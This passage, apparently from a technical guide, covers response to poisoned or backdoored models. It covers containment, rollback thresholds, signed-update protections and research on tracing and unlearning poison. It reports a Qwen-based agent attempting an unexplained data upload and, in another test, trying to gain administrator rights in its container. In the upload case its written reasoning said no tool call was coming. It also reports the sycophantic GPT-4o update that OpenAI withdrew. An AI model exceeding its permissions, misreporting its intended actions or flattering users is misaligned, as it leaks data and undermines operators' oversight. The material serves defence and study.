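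Many researchers favoured the training explanation. Companies train agents in thousands of simulated workplaces, and if Alibaba's simulations regularly saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned to do so by default. Сизов (2026) reported in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* that Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said the company had seen its own models pick up odd habits in training and that intent was very hard to establish.

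*Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), published by the security company Check Point on 29 October, describes a test of the backdoor theory that replayed the moment of the upload 64 times. In each replay, the model completed the recorded command, which was cut off after the test string and just before the destination. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that the model named 52 different hosts across the replays, some of them invalid or apparently on the local machine. A second experiment started earlier in the record, where the model checks for the download programs curl and wget. Swapping the order of the two names changed how often the model went on to write a network command with curl.

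These results are strong evidence against a backdoor built to send data to one server, because that server would appear in almost every replay. The 64 replays produced 52 different hosts, so no host can have appeared more than 13 times, or 20%. Allowing for chance, the most common host's true share in this situation is unlikely to exceed 30%.

The replays are weaker evidence against a backdoor whose destinations vary, because different host names can belong to the same owner. Cloud companies often give each storage bucket its own host name. A single owner is less likely in Cohere's reproduction, however, because its 64 generated addresses included Amazon and Microsoft hosts as well as placeholders.

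As Wes points out and Check Point acknowledges, replays that start in the middle of an upload command can't show how often the model begins one. Even 64 fresh runs of the whole task without an upload would only show, with 95% confidence, that the model uploads in fewer than about 4.6% of runs. If the model uploads in one call in 100,000, the upper limit Cohere gave, it would take about 300,000 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing another upload.

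Running other models on the same task would help narrow down the cause. If they made similar uploads at a similar rate, the cause would probably be something common to agents. If only Qwen did so, it could be either a training habit or a backdoor, and the best evidence would be in Alibaba's training records. Based on what Cohere and Check Point have published, a training habit is more likely than a backdoor.

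An operator can act on an alarm before knowing whether it is an attack. Wes concludes that the evidence supports a finding of unsafe action but doesn't prove a backdoor, and advises against giving the model broad freedom to act until someone investigates further. Cohere estimates that an operator whose agents take 10 million steps a week might face up to 100 of these upload attempts, and each could leak data whatever its cause.

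### Containment and its costs

Containment limits the damage while the diagnosis continues. The least disruptive measure is usually to stop the system from learning. The bank can cancel Sunday's retraining, and the company can stop collecting ratings for its next adapter. The company should also freeze the assistant's retrieval index and any agent memory, since Zhang and colleagues list newly added content as another route for live poisoning. New records can go into a separate store for later screening. Performance will decline slowly during the pause, as the fraud model misses the latest tricks and the assistant quotes last week's prices. Pausing also doesn't remove any poison the model has already learned.

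Removing an agent's tools takes effect at once, and the assistant can still answer most questions without permission to send email or approve purchases. Cornelißen recommends blocking all outgoing traffic from agents except to destinations that the task needs, and blocking the address that supplies cloud access keys. He also recommends disabling unprivileged user namespaces, a Linux feature, because in another Cohere test the Qwen model tried to use it to gain administrator rights inside its container. Logs need to include blocked calls, because Cohere learned of the upload only by recording them. Reading the model's reasoning would not have been enough, because the model had written that no tool call was coming.

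These restrictions can break legitimate work. Wes suggests starting with one task that shouldn't need the network, removing its access, and confirming that it still works. An operator who does this before an incident will know which permissions they can withdraw without stopping the service.

Revoking credentials stops an intruder from using stolen passwords and keys elsewhere. The operator should revoke every credential that the affected machine could read, because logs may not show which ones the intruder copied. The operator should first isolate that machine, and then give the new credentials only to clean machines, because malware on the affected machine may steal them too. Every program that uses an old key will stop working until someone updates it. A list of which programs use which keys can shorten that interruption from days to hours.

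A fallback replaces the suspect model altogether. The assistant could show the relevant documents without writing an answer, as long as the documents themselves are not suspect. The bank has a harder choice, because checking 200,000 payments a day by hand would take more than 3,300 hours at a minute each. If it switched to fixed rules that catch 60% of frauds instead of the model's usual 90%, another 300 frauds a day would get through. The poisoning in the earlier example let through only another 100, so this fallback would do three times as much harm as the attack. An older verified model would probably be better.

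### Rolling back before the cause is known

Suppose an attack would cost the bank 50,000 euros an hour, and an older model costs 2,000 euros an hour more to run than the current one because it misses more new kinds of fraud. If p is the probability that the alarm is an attack, staying with the current model costs 50,000p an hour on average. Rolling back costs 2,000 whether or not there is an attack. It pays when

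p > 2,000 / 50,000 = 4%.

The bank can estimate p from its own alarms. Suppose it gets 12 false alarms a year and expects one alarm from a real attack every two years. The probability that a given alarm is an attack is then 0.5/12.5, also 4%. At that probability the two choices cost the same on average, so the bank loses nothing by running a ten-minute hash check first.

Suppose the check finds an unexplained mismatch in 60% of attacks and 1% of false alarms. A mismatch raises p from 4% to about 71%, so the bank should roll back. A match lowers p to about 1.7%, so the bank should keep the current model while it continues the diagnosis.

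Waiting makes less sense when the starting probability is higher. If p is 20% before the check, a match lowers it only to about 9%, which is still above the threshold. The bank would roll back whatever the result, so waiting ten minutes would only add a cost of about 1,300 euros on average. It should save the evidence, roll back and then run the check.

The 4% threshold assumes that rolling back stops the attack. If the older model may contain the same poison, rolling back stops the attack only with some probability r, and the condition becomes

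p > 2,000 / (50,000r).

When r is 50%, the threshold is 8%. If every stored model learned from the same bad records, r is zero and rolling back is never worthwhile.

Switching can also have a one-off cost, say 30,000 euros in staff time and disruption. If the diagnosis takes six hours, rolling back then costs 42,000 euros in total, compared with 300,000 for six hours of attack, so the threshold rises to 14%. A longer diagnosis spreads the one-off cost over more hours and brings the threshold back towards 4%.

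Averages are a poor guide when the damage could be permanent. A bank can refund a stolen payment but can't recall customer records that an agent has sent to a stranger, so it might act well below 4% when customer records are at risk. The calculation also compares only two options. If all the suspicious payments go to one merchant, holding that merchant's payments for review may cost less than replacing the model.

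If the older model has a known weakness, an attacker who knows the rule could set off a false alarm to bring that model back into service. The bank should therefore regularly test its fallback model against recent attacks and be suspicious of an alarm that is unusually easy to trigger.

### Published incident-response guides

NIST published the third revision of its guide to computer incidents, Special Publication 800-61, in April 2025. The guide follows NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which calls for preserving the integrity and provenance of incident data and for checking backups before restoring from them. Checking backups directly affects r, the chance that a rollback works. The guide covers computer systems in general, so an operator has to add steps specific to models, such as rerunning an input on a stored version.

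The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published response playbooks for federal agencies in 2021. Their containment steps include capturing forensic images, isolating machines and changing passwords. For a model server, the operator has to capture the image before any restart and include GPU memory. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, from January 2025, explains what companies can voluntarily tell the agency and one another about an AI incident. Sharing this information could help most with a supplier's model, because several customers who compare dates can recognise a shared fault much faster than one customer alone.

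The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) comes closest of these guides to the diagnosis described here. It adapts the usual response cycle to AI systems and includes playbooks for particular kinds of attack. Operators could use it as the overall plan and add their own hashes, test inputs and rollback threshold, which depend on the system they run.

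## Returning to a verified version

An organization that rolls back a system has to choose which version to restore. After an attack, the previous version is often a bad choice, because it may contain the same tampering and still have passed the same tests as the current one.

### Choosing the restore point

Suppose the bank retrains its fraud model every seven days, including on day 98. An attacker starts adding poisoned records on day 100, and the bank discovers them on day 170. The model in service dates from day 168. That model and the nine before it were all trained on poisoned records, so the last clean version is from day 98. The bank can restore it only if it has kept the last 11 versions. If it has kept only eight, the oldest is from day 119, and none of them is clean.

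An operator that retrains every R days and wants to be able to recover from a dwell time of D days has to keep

N = ⌈D/R⌉ + 1

versions, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For the bank, that is 70/7 + 1 = 11. To cover a dwell time of 180 days, it would need 27. Fraud models are small, so storing 27 of them costs little, but routine clean-up can delete them anyway. Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* explains that large numbers of models made its servers slower to restart and that many older models received no traffic, so Uber began retiring models automatically. An operator that does this should remove old models from the servers but keep them in the release store.

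The bank also can't be sure the attack began on day 100, which is only the date of the earliest bad record it has found. If the attack began on day 97, day 98's model is poisoned too and the bank needs day 91's. Before choosing day 98's model, investigators should search the preceding weeks for records that share an account, device or merchant with the known bad ones. They shouldn't rely on the dates in the records, because an attacker with database access can backdate them. A backdated record would change the hash of an old day's file, so the stored hashes show roughly when the record was added.

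Many automatic systems choose the restore point differently. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes one that returns to the "last known good version" if error rates, response times or processor use cross a threshold during a release. This works well for a release that crashes, but the bank's poisoned models would cross none of those thresholds, so such a system would classify day 161's model as good.

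Restoring an earlier model doesn't remove the poisoned records from the training data. Suppose the bank stops the attacker on day 170 but doesn't delete those records. Each training set covers 90 days, so the last poisoned record stays in the window until day 260. The retraining on day 259 would still include it, and the first retraining without poisoned records would be on day 266. By then the model from day 98 would be 168 days old. The bank therefore has to remove the poisoned records before it retrains, which is easier if it has kept each version's training data as well as the model, as AWS recommends.

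### Making the switch

A careful switch has six steps:

1. **Verify the stored release.** Check its signature, its signer and every hash.
2. **Start it beside the current version**, on machines the intruder hasn't touched.
3. **Run the baseline tests stored with that release.** Day 98's model should reproduce the scores it gave on day 98, which will differ from the current model's.
4. **Send it a small share of the traffic** and watch for errors.
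5. **Move the rest of the traffic.**
6. **Keep the tampered version**, disconnected from the network, for investigators to study.

Cloud services automate much of this. AWS's *Blue/Green Deployments* describes how SageMaker starts a second group of servers, shifts traffic to them and monitors them for a set time, called the baking period. In the example in AWS's *Use canary traffic shifting*, 25% of the traffic moves first. If an alarm goes off, SageMaker returns all traffic to the old servers. Otherwise, it moves the remaining traffic and shuts the old servers down.

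AWS designed these defaults for ordinary updates, and two of them are dangerous after an attack. The old servers are then the tampered ones, so a false alarm about slow responses would send traffic back to the attacker's model. Shutting those servers down at the end of the update would also destroy the evidence in their memory. The operator should copy the memory before shutdown and set the alarm to trigger a different fallback, such as fixed rules.

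A gradual switch also gives the attacker more time. One of AWS's example alarms uses data from the last two ten-minute periods. If the attack costs the bank 50,000 euros an hour and 75% of payments still go through the tampered model for those 20 minutes, the wait costs 12,500 euros. During that time, the restored model scores about 700 payments, of which three or four are frauds. Those payments are enough to reveal a crash, but they include far too few frauds to measure how much fraud the model catches.

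The bank could learn more by running all 200,000 of yesterday's payments through the restored model before the switch. It could also use shadow testing, in which a model scores live payments without affecting decisions. DoorDash, the delivery company, first runs new anti-fraud models this way on 1% of traffic. Shadow testing protects customers from a faulty replacement, but the tampered model keeps making the decisions until the test ends, so the test should be short during an attack.

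The time a rollback takes depends mostly on how much the operator has prepared. The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Method | How it works | Speed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing spare copy | A second version is already running, and the operator redirects requests to it | Seconds to minutes | Up to twice as many servers, all the time |
| Pointer change in a model registry | The operator changes which version the catalogue lists as current, and the servers load it | Minutes | Storage, and reduced capacity while models load |
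| Full redeployment | The operator builds new servers with clean software and then loads the model | Tens of minutes to a day | Two sets of servers during the switch, and staff time |

For the assistant, a pointer change would take about two minutes per server, the time needed to download, hash and load the 16-gigabyte base model. This method is safe only if the server itself has not been tampered with. If an intruder has had administrator rights on the machine, the company needs a full redeployment.

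Switching to a spare copy is the fastest option, but it helps only if the copy is clean. Most operators would keep last week's model ready because it is the best replacement for a release that crashes. On day 170, however, last week's model is the poisoned one from day 161. The bank could keep last week's model running as a spare and retrieve older ones from the registry.

Published recovery times vary widely. In November 2025, the internet company Cloudflare had a major outage after a faulty file reached its bot-detection system. According to ilert's *Postmortem Library*, failures began at 11:20 UTC. Finding the cause took about three hours, partly because staff first suspected an attack. Engineers then replaced the file worldwide in six minutes, between 14:24 and 14:30, but service was not fully normal until 17:06. Replacing a whole language model can take far longer, and Uber says it still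 has to develop rollback methods suited to large models.

### Parts that have to move together

A rollback can restore the right model and still fail because another part of the system has changed. Suppose one feature was the payment divided by the customer's average, and on day 130 the bank's engineers changed it to a percentage. A payment 1.2 times the average used to give 1.2 and now gives 120. The restored model from day 98 learned from ratios, so it treats this ordinary payment as 120 times the customer's average and blocks it. The bank then rejects most of its customers' payments, even though every hash of the model matches.

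The baseline tests catch this only if they start from raw payments. If the bank stored the computed features instead, the old model receives 1.2 in the test, gives the right score and passes. Smaller mismatches are harder to notice. Uber requires the code that fills in missing values to be identical in training and in service, because a difference there can change predictions without causing an error.

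A mismatch of this kind caused Cloudflare's outage, though in an update rather than a rollback. Converge Digest reported that a database change put duplicate entries into the file that lists the bot detector's features. The file doubled in size and exceeded the serving software's limit of 200 features, causing the software to crash.

The assistant has more parts that depend on one another:

- **Adapter and base model.** An adapter stores corrections to one particular set of weights. If the company restores an older base model and keeps the new adapter, it adds those corrections to weights they don't fit.
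- **Tokenizer.** It has to assign the same token numbers that the restored model learned.
- **System prompt and tools.** An older model may not understand the format in which a newer prompt asks it to call tools. If the attacker changed the prompt, restoring only the model leaves the attack in place.
- **Retrieval index and embedding model.** The embedding model turns each passage and each question into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the search returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. Both have to come from the same embedding model.

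A search can return the wrong document when the index and the embedding model don't match. Suppose the current model gives the holiday policy the vector (1, 0) and the expenses policy (0, 1). The older model uses the two positions the other way round, so it turns a question about holidays into (0, 1). If the company restores the older model but keeps the current index, the similarity (the sum of the products of matching entries) is 0 for the holiday policy and 1 for the expenses policy. The search then returns the expenses policy without any error. If the two models produced vectors of different lengths, the search would fail outright, which would be easier to notice.

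The company can restore the index by loading a copy from before the false document arrived and then adding the documents it has approved since. It also has to clear any saved answers that drew on the false document. Zhang and colleagues list reuse of stale context and shared memory among the ways information leaks from one user's session into another's.

Agent memory is harder to restore because it contains useful work. Suppose the assistant has written 6,000 notes since the tampering began, and 40 of them came from a false supplier page or from earlier notes based on it. If each note records its origin, the company can delete only those 40. Without that record, it has to delete all 6,000 or trust notes it can't check. If the attacker had tampered with the model itself, even notes with a trustworthy origin would be suspect, because the tampered model wrote them.

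Some rollbacks deliberately restore only part of a system. Oracle's *Rolling Back Updates* explains that returning an Exadata database machine to an earlier system image doesn't roll back its firmware, the software built into the hardware. This works because Oracle's older software supports the later firmware. An operator who wants to keep a newer graphics driver under an older model would have to test that combination itself. Oracle advises customers who have modified their system files to rehearse a rollback on a test machine.

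### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

One of the best-documented rollbacks of a language model had nothing to do with an attack. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version became sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timing:

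| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The release begins |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full return to the previous version of GPT-4o, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI says the rollback took a day because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the previous version back first and that paying users were due to get it later on 29 April. In the meantime, OpenAI reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, which a company can edit much faster than it can replace a model on thousands of servers. An operator under attack could also change the prompt during a rollback,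 although a prompt is a weak defense against a backdoor in the weights.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined badly, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

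OpenAI could easily choose which version to restore because it noticed the fault within three days and knew which release had caused it. The previous version had presumably passed much the same tests, so the better evidence for it was that people had used it without the same trouble. Ordinary use is much weaker evidence after an attack, because users might never notice a backdoor.

OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user could make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Restoring the model doesn't remove what ChatGPT has stored about its users. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

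### When the rollback is the attack

Old releases keep their valid signatures, so an attacker can also use a rollback to bring back a version with a known weakness. MITRE's *TID-216* describes how a hacking group called BlackTech installs older firmware on devices and exploits its flaws to run the group's own code. Recovery features can allow such rollbacks, as in the Bitdefender Box 1, a security device for home networks. According to a vulnerability record published by GCVE, anyone within Wi-Fi range could install an older version signed by Bitdefender while the device was in recovery mode.

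The Update Framework, usually called TUF, is a specification for secure software updates that prevents this. It adds version numbers and expiry dates to signed lists of files. A server that uses TUF checks an update in five steps:

1. **Root.** It updates its list of trusted keys. Each new list needs enough signatures from both the old keys and the new ones.
2. **Timestamp.** It downloads a small file that identifies the current snapshot. It rejects the file if its version number is lower than the last one it accepted or if the file has expired.
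3. **Snapshot.** It downloads a list of the current version number of every targets file. It rejects the list if any of those numbers has gone down, which also stops an attacker from combining lists from different releases.
4. **Targets.** It downloads the targets file, which gives the size and hash of each model file, and checks its signatures, version and expiry date.
5. **Download.** It downloads the model and compares it with the hash.

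The version numbers belong to the signed lists, not the models, so an authorised rollback is still possible. Suppose day 98's targets file was version 14 and day 168's was version 24. To return to day 98's model, the bank signs version 25, which contains the old model's hash, and issues a new snapshot and timestamp. The servers accept it because 25 is higher than 24. If an attacker sends the original version 14, the servers reject it, even though it lists the same model. Memfault, which distributes updates to devices, similarly recommends that customers who have to withdraw a release rebuild the earlier one under a new, higher number.

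Expiry dates limit how long an attacker can hide the rollback. Someone who controls the connection to a few of the bank's servers could keep sending them version 24, so they would never receive version 25 and would continue to run the poisoned model. This is a freeze attack in TUF's terminology. If each timestamp expires after a day, those servers will detect a problem within a day. TUF leaves the response to the operator, so the bank has to decide in advance whether a server with an expired timestamp should stop or continue.

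The Update Framework (TUF) can require several signatures on a list of approved files, so one stolen key isn't enough to authorise a rollback. The specification recommends keeping most keys offline. This slows an emergency rollback because the operator has to reach the people who hold the keys, possibly outside working hours.

An attacker who does get enough keys can block the operator's updates by signing version 1,000,000. The bank's genuine version 25 then looks like a rollback, and the servers reject it. Under TUF, the operator fixes this by replacing the timestamp and snapshot keys, which makes each server delete its stored timestamp and snapshot and accept lower version numbers again. The stored numbers also need protection on the server. MITRE warns that an attacker who can lower a device's stored security version can then install older firmware.

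Version numbers don't show which old versions are dangerous. Trusted Firmware-M's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* solves this for small devices with a separate security counter, which the developer raises only after fixing a security flaw. A device accepts an older version with the same counter as the current version, but refuses one with a lower counter. Uptane's *Exceptional operations* describes a similar release counter for car software updates.

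The bank could use a counter in the same way. Suppose day 98's model has counter 3, and the bank raised the counter to 4 on day 140 after fixing a way to evade the model. The servers would then refuse day 98's model, which is the right result because criminals may still know how to evade it. If the bank has to restore that model anyway, it can add a fixed rule that blocks the evasion and reissue the model with counter 5. The servers will then also refuse all ten poisoned versions.

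If the bank raises the counter before confirming that the new version works, it blocks the old version and has nothing to return to if the new one fails. MITRE describes a compromise in which a device can return to the old version until a management service confirms that the new one works. Until then, an attacker can still restore the old version, along with its flaws.

### Devices in the field

Rollback is hardest on devices that engineers can't easily reach, such as cameras or payment terminals that run a small model, because someone may have to visit every device if a recovery fails. A 2017 draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (published in final form in 2018 as SP 800-193) describes three tasks for a device: protecting its firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting any that happen, and recovering from them.

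The draft guidelines cover firmware, but the same rules make sense for a model on the device. They recommend protecting the recovery copy separately, so that an attack on the running copy alone cannot make the device unrecoverable. They also warn that attackers may reach the backups. In their example of a recovery order, the device tries the last known good state, then an earlier saved state, then a copy from the company's remote storage, and finally the factory defaults. For a terminal, the factory default could be a simple set of fraud rules in read-only memory.

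Two other points in the draft apply beyond small devices. A device must not rely on recovery instructions stored in the same settings it is trying to repair, because the attacker may have changed them too. For the same reason, the bank shouldn't keep its rollback script on the servers it may need to restore. The draft also lets a device treat its settings as "known good" once it has restarted successfully with them. This test is reasonable for catching a setting that stops a device from starting, but it would miss a backdoored model, which starts normally.

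SP 800-193 also matters for large servers, because its list of components with their own firmware includes graphics processors, network cards and disk drives. An intruder with full control of a server could have altered that firmware. Restoring the model or even reinstalling the operating system wouldn't remove the change, so the operator should check the firmware before using the machine again.

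### Recoveries that fail

A common mistake would be to restore the model but leave the weekly retraining switched on. If the bank restores day 98's model on day 170, the recovery would last only five days, because the next retraining, on day 175, uses records from days 86 to 175, and 71 of those 90 days contain poison. The assistant has the same problem if the false document is still in the company's shared folder, because the next index update will copy it back in.

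The backup may also contain the tampering. An intruder who had access for 70 days had time to look for the release store, and a model that was already poisoned when the bank signed it will pass every hash check. The bank should keep some copies in an account that its ordinary administrators can't change. It should also run new backdoor tests on an old version before restoring it, because researchers may have published better scanners since the bank approved it.

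A clean model can also be too old for current conditions. Fraud labels take about 30 days to confirm, so the newest confirmed frauds in day 98's training data date from about day 68. By day 170 they are 102 days old. Suppose the model's catch rate on current fraud has fallen from 90% to 84%. It now misses 60 more frauds a day than before, while the poisoned model misses 100 more, so restoring it still helps. If its catch rate falls another half a percentage point a week, it will be as bad as the poisoned model after eight weeks, on day 226. The poisoned data doesn't leave the training window until day 260, so the bank can't simply wait for that. It could detect such declines by testing its stored models on recent payments every month, which would also reveal any that need a data feed the bank has since cancelled.

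When no stored model is good enough, the operator needs a fallback that works without one. After its outage, Cloudflare reviewed what each important product should do if its configuration fails. Where possible, the product now uses the last known good configuration, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". Otherwise it either lets traffic through with reduced checks ("fail open") or stops it ("fail close"), depending on which does less harm.

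The bank could use the old model for most payments, hold those to the attacker's merchant, and have investigators check the riskiest of the rest. This works better than approving everything, which would let through all 1,000 frauds a day, or blocking everything, which would stop 199,000 honest payments. Ten investigators who each spend a minute per payment for seven hours can check 4,200 a day, or about 2% of the total.

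People could also take over part of the assistant's work. Answering all 2,000 daily questions, at five minutes each, would take about 24 people working seven hours a day. If staff answered only questions about suppliers and purchases, and those made up 5% of the total, the work would take just over eight hours a day. The company should choose these people and give them the documents they need before an incident, because they won't be able to use the assistant to find them during one.

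## Repairing a model when no clean version exists

Suppose the bank discovers on day 170 that an attacker has been poisoning its data since day 100, and that routine clean-up has deleted every model from before day 119. The bank then has to build a new model or repair a poisoned one. The company with the assistant has the same problem if its downloaded base model contains a backdoor and no clean copy exists. The table ranks the options by how trustworthy the resulting model is, from most to least.

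| Option | What it needs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch on cleaned data | The training data and a way to find the bad records | A full training run | Any poison left in the data enters the new model |
| Retrain from an early checkpoint | A checkpoint from before the first bad record | The rest of the training run | The first bad record may be older than it seems |
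| Unlearn the poison | Some of the bad records | Usually far less than retraining | Part of the effect may remain, and accuracy may fall |
| Fine-tune, prune or edit the weights | The weights and often a few hundred clean examples | Seconds to hours | The backdoor may survive or return easily |
| Filter inputs for a known trigger | The trigger | Very little | Variants of the trigger get through |

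Retraining suits the bank because it already retrains every Sunday. If it has kept its daily data files, it can recreate the model it deleted by training on days 9 to 98. It can then add newer records, leaving out all those that involve the suspect merchant or accounts opened in the same week, even if it hasn't proved them bad. This discards some honest purchases but removes more of the poisoned records.

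Few companies can afford to train a language model from scratch, so restarting from a checkpoint saved before the poisoning is more attractive. Suppose a developer trains a model for 100,000 steps and the poison came in a dataset added at step 70,000. Restarting there repeats only 30% of the work. But if 250 poisoned documents were scattered randomly through the whole run, the first would appear on average about 0.4% of the way through, and practically every checkpoint would be suspect.

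### Tracing poison from one bad output

An investigation often starts with a single wrong answer, such as a fraud that the model should have blocked. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to trace such a mistake to poisoned training examples. The method groups the examples and tests whether the model would still make the mistake without a given group. If it would, the method rules out that group and repeats the process on the rest. Across six attacks on image and malware classifiers, more than 98% of the examples it identified as poisoned were in fact poisoned, and it found more than 96% of all poisoned examples.

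Influence functions give each training example a score instead. For a training example z and a bad output z′, the score is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the loss, which measures the model's error. The gradient ∇L lists how the loss changes as each weight changes, and the Hessian H describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. The score estimates how much the loss on z′ would fall if z counted slightly more in training. Here the software calculates the loss on z′ using the wrong label the model gave, so a high score means z supports the mistake.

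In deep networks, these scores alone are unreliable. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, found that a leading version identified only a few of the poisoned examples and also flagged many clean ones. Their own method measures how the scores change when they alter the bad case:

1. Calculate the influence of every training example on one misclassified image.
2. Give the image a random label and blur it, rotate it or change its colours.
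3. Calculate the scores again and record how far each one moved.
4. Repeat with other alterations.
5. Flag the training examples whose scores fell sharply under nearly all of them.

The poisoned examples supported one particular wrong label, so their influence scores drop sharply when the label changes. The scores of clean examples do not move in a consistent direction. In a test with 125 poisoned images among 50,000, the scores of all 125 fell under each alteration shown.

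Li and colleagues tested three attacks on image classifiers, including Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack. They compared Δ-Influence with five other detectors, including activation clustering and spectral signatures. Removing the examples that Δ-Influence flagged gave the best repair in every setting. Retraining still worked well when a detector wrongly flagged a few clean examples, but methods that edit weights directly lost a lot of accuracy when it flagged many.

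The repetition in step 4 matters at the bank's scale. Suppose a clean record's score falls sharply under 30% of alterations. If the alterations were independent, the chance of a sharp fall under all ten would be 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. That would still flag about 106 of 18 million clean records, which investigators could manage. In practice the alterations overlap, so the number would be higher. The bank would also have to devise its own alterations, because image alterations such as blurring don't apply to payment records. The formula also needs gradients, which the decision-tree models common in fraud detection don't have.

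### When investigators find only part of the poison

Most research on unlearning concerns privacy. When a person asks a company to delete their data, the company knows which records to remove, and the ideal result is a model retrained without them. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* that this ideal fails after an attack because the company rarely knows all the records the attacker corrupted. If it finds 300 of 500 poisoned examples and retrains without them, the new model still learns from the other 200.

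Goel and colleagues define corrective unlearning as removing the effect of all the manipulated data, S_m, when the operator has identified only a subset, S_f. The identified share is

α = |S_f| / |S_m|.

Researchers judge a repair by measuring the repaired model's accuracy separately on the inputs that the manipulation affected, such as images with a backdoor trigger, and on all other inputs.

In the researchers' main test, 500 of 50,000 training images contained a small white patch and a false label. Retraining without the poisoned images they had identified didn't help until they had found at least 80% of them. They saw similar trends with only 100 poisoned images. When they swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs, retraining improved steadily as they identified more of the bad labels. The 80% threshold therefore applies to one kind of attack, and the bank shouldn't assume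 that finding 80% of its poisoned records is enough.

One method worked with far less. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) looks for weights that matter much more to the identified poison than to the training data as a whole, and shrinks them. If Fᵢ is the importance of weight θᵢ to all the data and Pᵢ is its importance to the identified poison, SSD changes the weight when Pᵢ > a·Fᵢ:

θᵢ → min(λFᵢ/Pᵢ, 1) · θᵢ.

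The settings a and λ control how many weights change and by how much. With λ = 1, a weight that is 800 times as important to the poison shrinks to 1/800 of its value. SSD doesn't retrain the model, so the model can't relearn the backdoor from undetected poison.

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) largely removed the patch backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified. But accuracy on ordinary images fell by an average of 8.9 percentage points on one dataset, from 90.5%, and by 3.3 points on another. SSD failed completely on the swapped labels, probably because that damage is spread over many weights instead of concentrated in a few. Goel and colleagues left the study of attackers who know the unlearning method to future work.

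In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) reduced the damage to accuracy. They argue that SSD often shrinks the wrong weights because a weight with almost no measured importance to the ordinary data can have a huge ratio by accident. Their measure of importance produces fewer of these extreme ratios. They also choose the settings by watching accuracy on the identified poison, then go slightly further to allow for poison they haven't found. The table gives averages over tests in which they identified between one and all of the poisoned examples.

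| Method | Poison effect removed | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the identified poison | 40.7% | Not given |
| SSD | 83.4% | 5.7 points |
| Potion | 93.7% | 1.4 points |

Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, also report that existing methods degrade rapidly when less than 80% of the corrupted data has been identified. Their method, RELOAD, takes the gradient of the loss over the whole training set at the end of training and subtracts the gradient for the data to be kept, which leaves the part due to the bad data. It then takes one step to undo that part, resets the weights most closely tied to it, and fine-tunes the model on the kept data. In a test with 100 poisoned images, RELOAD restored high accuracy on the affected images when ten of the 100 had been identified. On a harder dataset, an older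 method did better but took much more computation.

Unlearning may fail even when every poisoned example is known. Li and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Pawelczyk and colleagues gave existing unlearning methods every poisoned example from a Witches' Brew attack, and the methods still failed. Only retraining without any of those examples removed the attack's effect. Because retraining is cheap for the bank, unlearning is best kept as a stopgap while investigators look for more poisoned examples.

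### Sharded training

Before any attack, an operator can set up training so that removing bad data later requires less retraining. In 2019, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to do this called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The operator divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions, for example by vote. To remove a record, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The operator also trains each model on its shard one slice at a time, saving a checkpoint before each slice, so retraining can start from the slice with the bad record.

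How much retraining the bank avoids depends on how the poisoned records are distributed among the shards. Suppose it uses 20 equal shards and an attacker's 250 records fall into them at random. The chance that a particular shard contains none of them is 0.95²⁵⁰, or about 2.7 in a million. The chance that at least one of the 20 shards contains none is about one in 18,500, so the bank would almost certainly have to retrain everything. If all 250 records were in one shard, it would retrain only 5%.

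The bank can limit how many shards the poison reaches by assigning whole accounts to shards instead of individual records. If the attacker used five accounts with 50 records each, the poison would reach at most five of the 20 shards, and the bank would retrain at most 25% of the shard models. Grouping accounts by the week they opened could put all five in one shard. That shard's model would train on all 250 poisoned records but would have only one of the 20 votes.

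Even if no attack happens, sharding leaves each model with only 4,500 of the bank's 90,000 fraud examples, which will probably make each model worse at recognising rare kinds of fraud. Running 20 copies of a large language model to answer each question would usually cost too much. SISA reduces the computation needed for retraining, but it removes only the records that someone has identified, so it doesn't solve the problem of hidden poison.

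### Fine-tuning, pruning and distillation in language models

Without its base model's training data, the company with the assistant can only change the model's weights. One of the best-known experiments on backdoors shows why the natural first attempt, more training on good behaviour, may fail.

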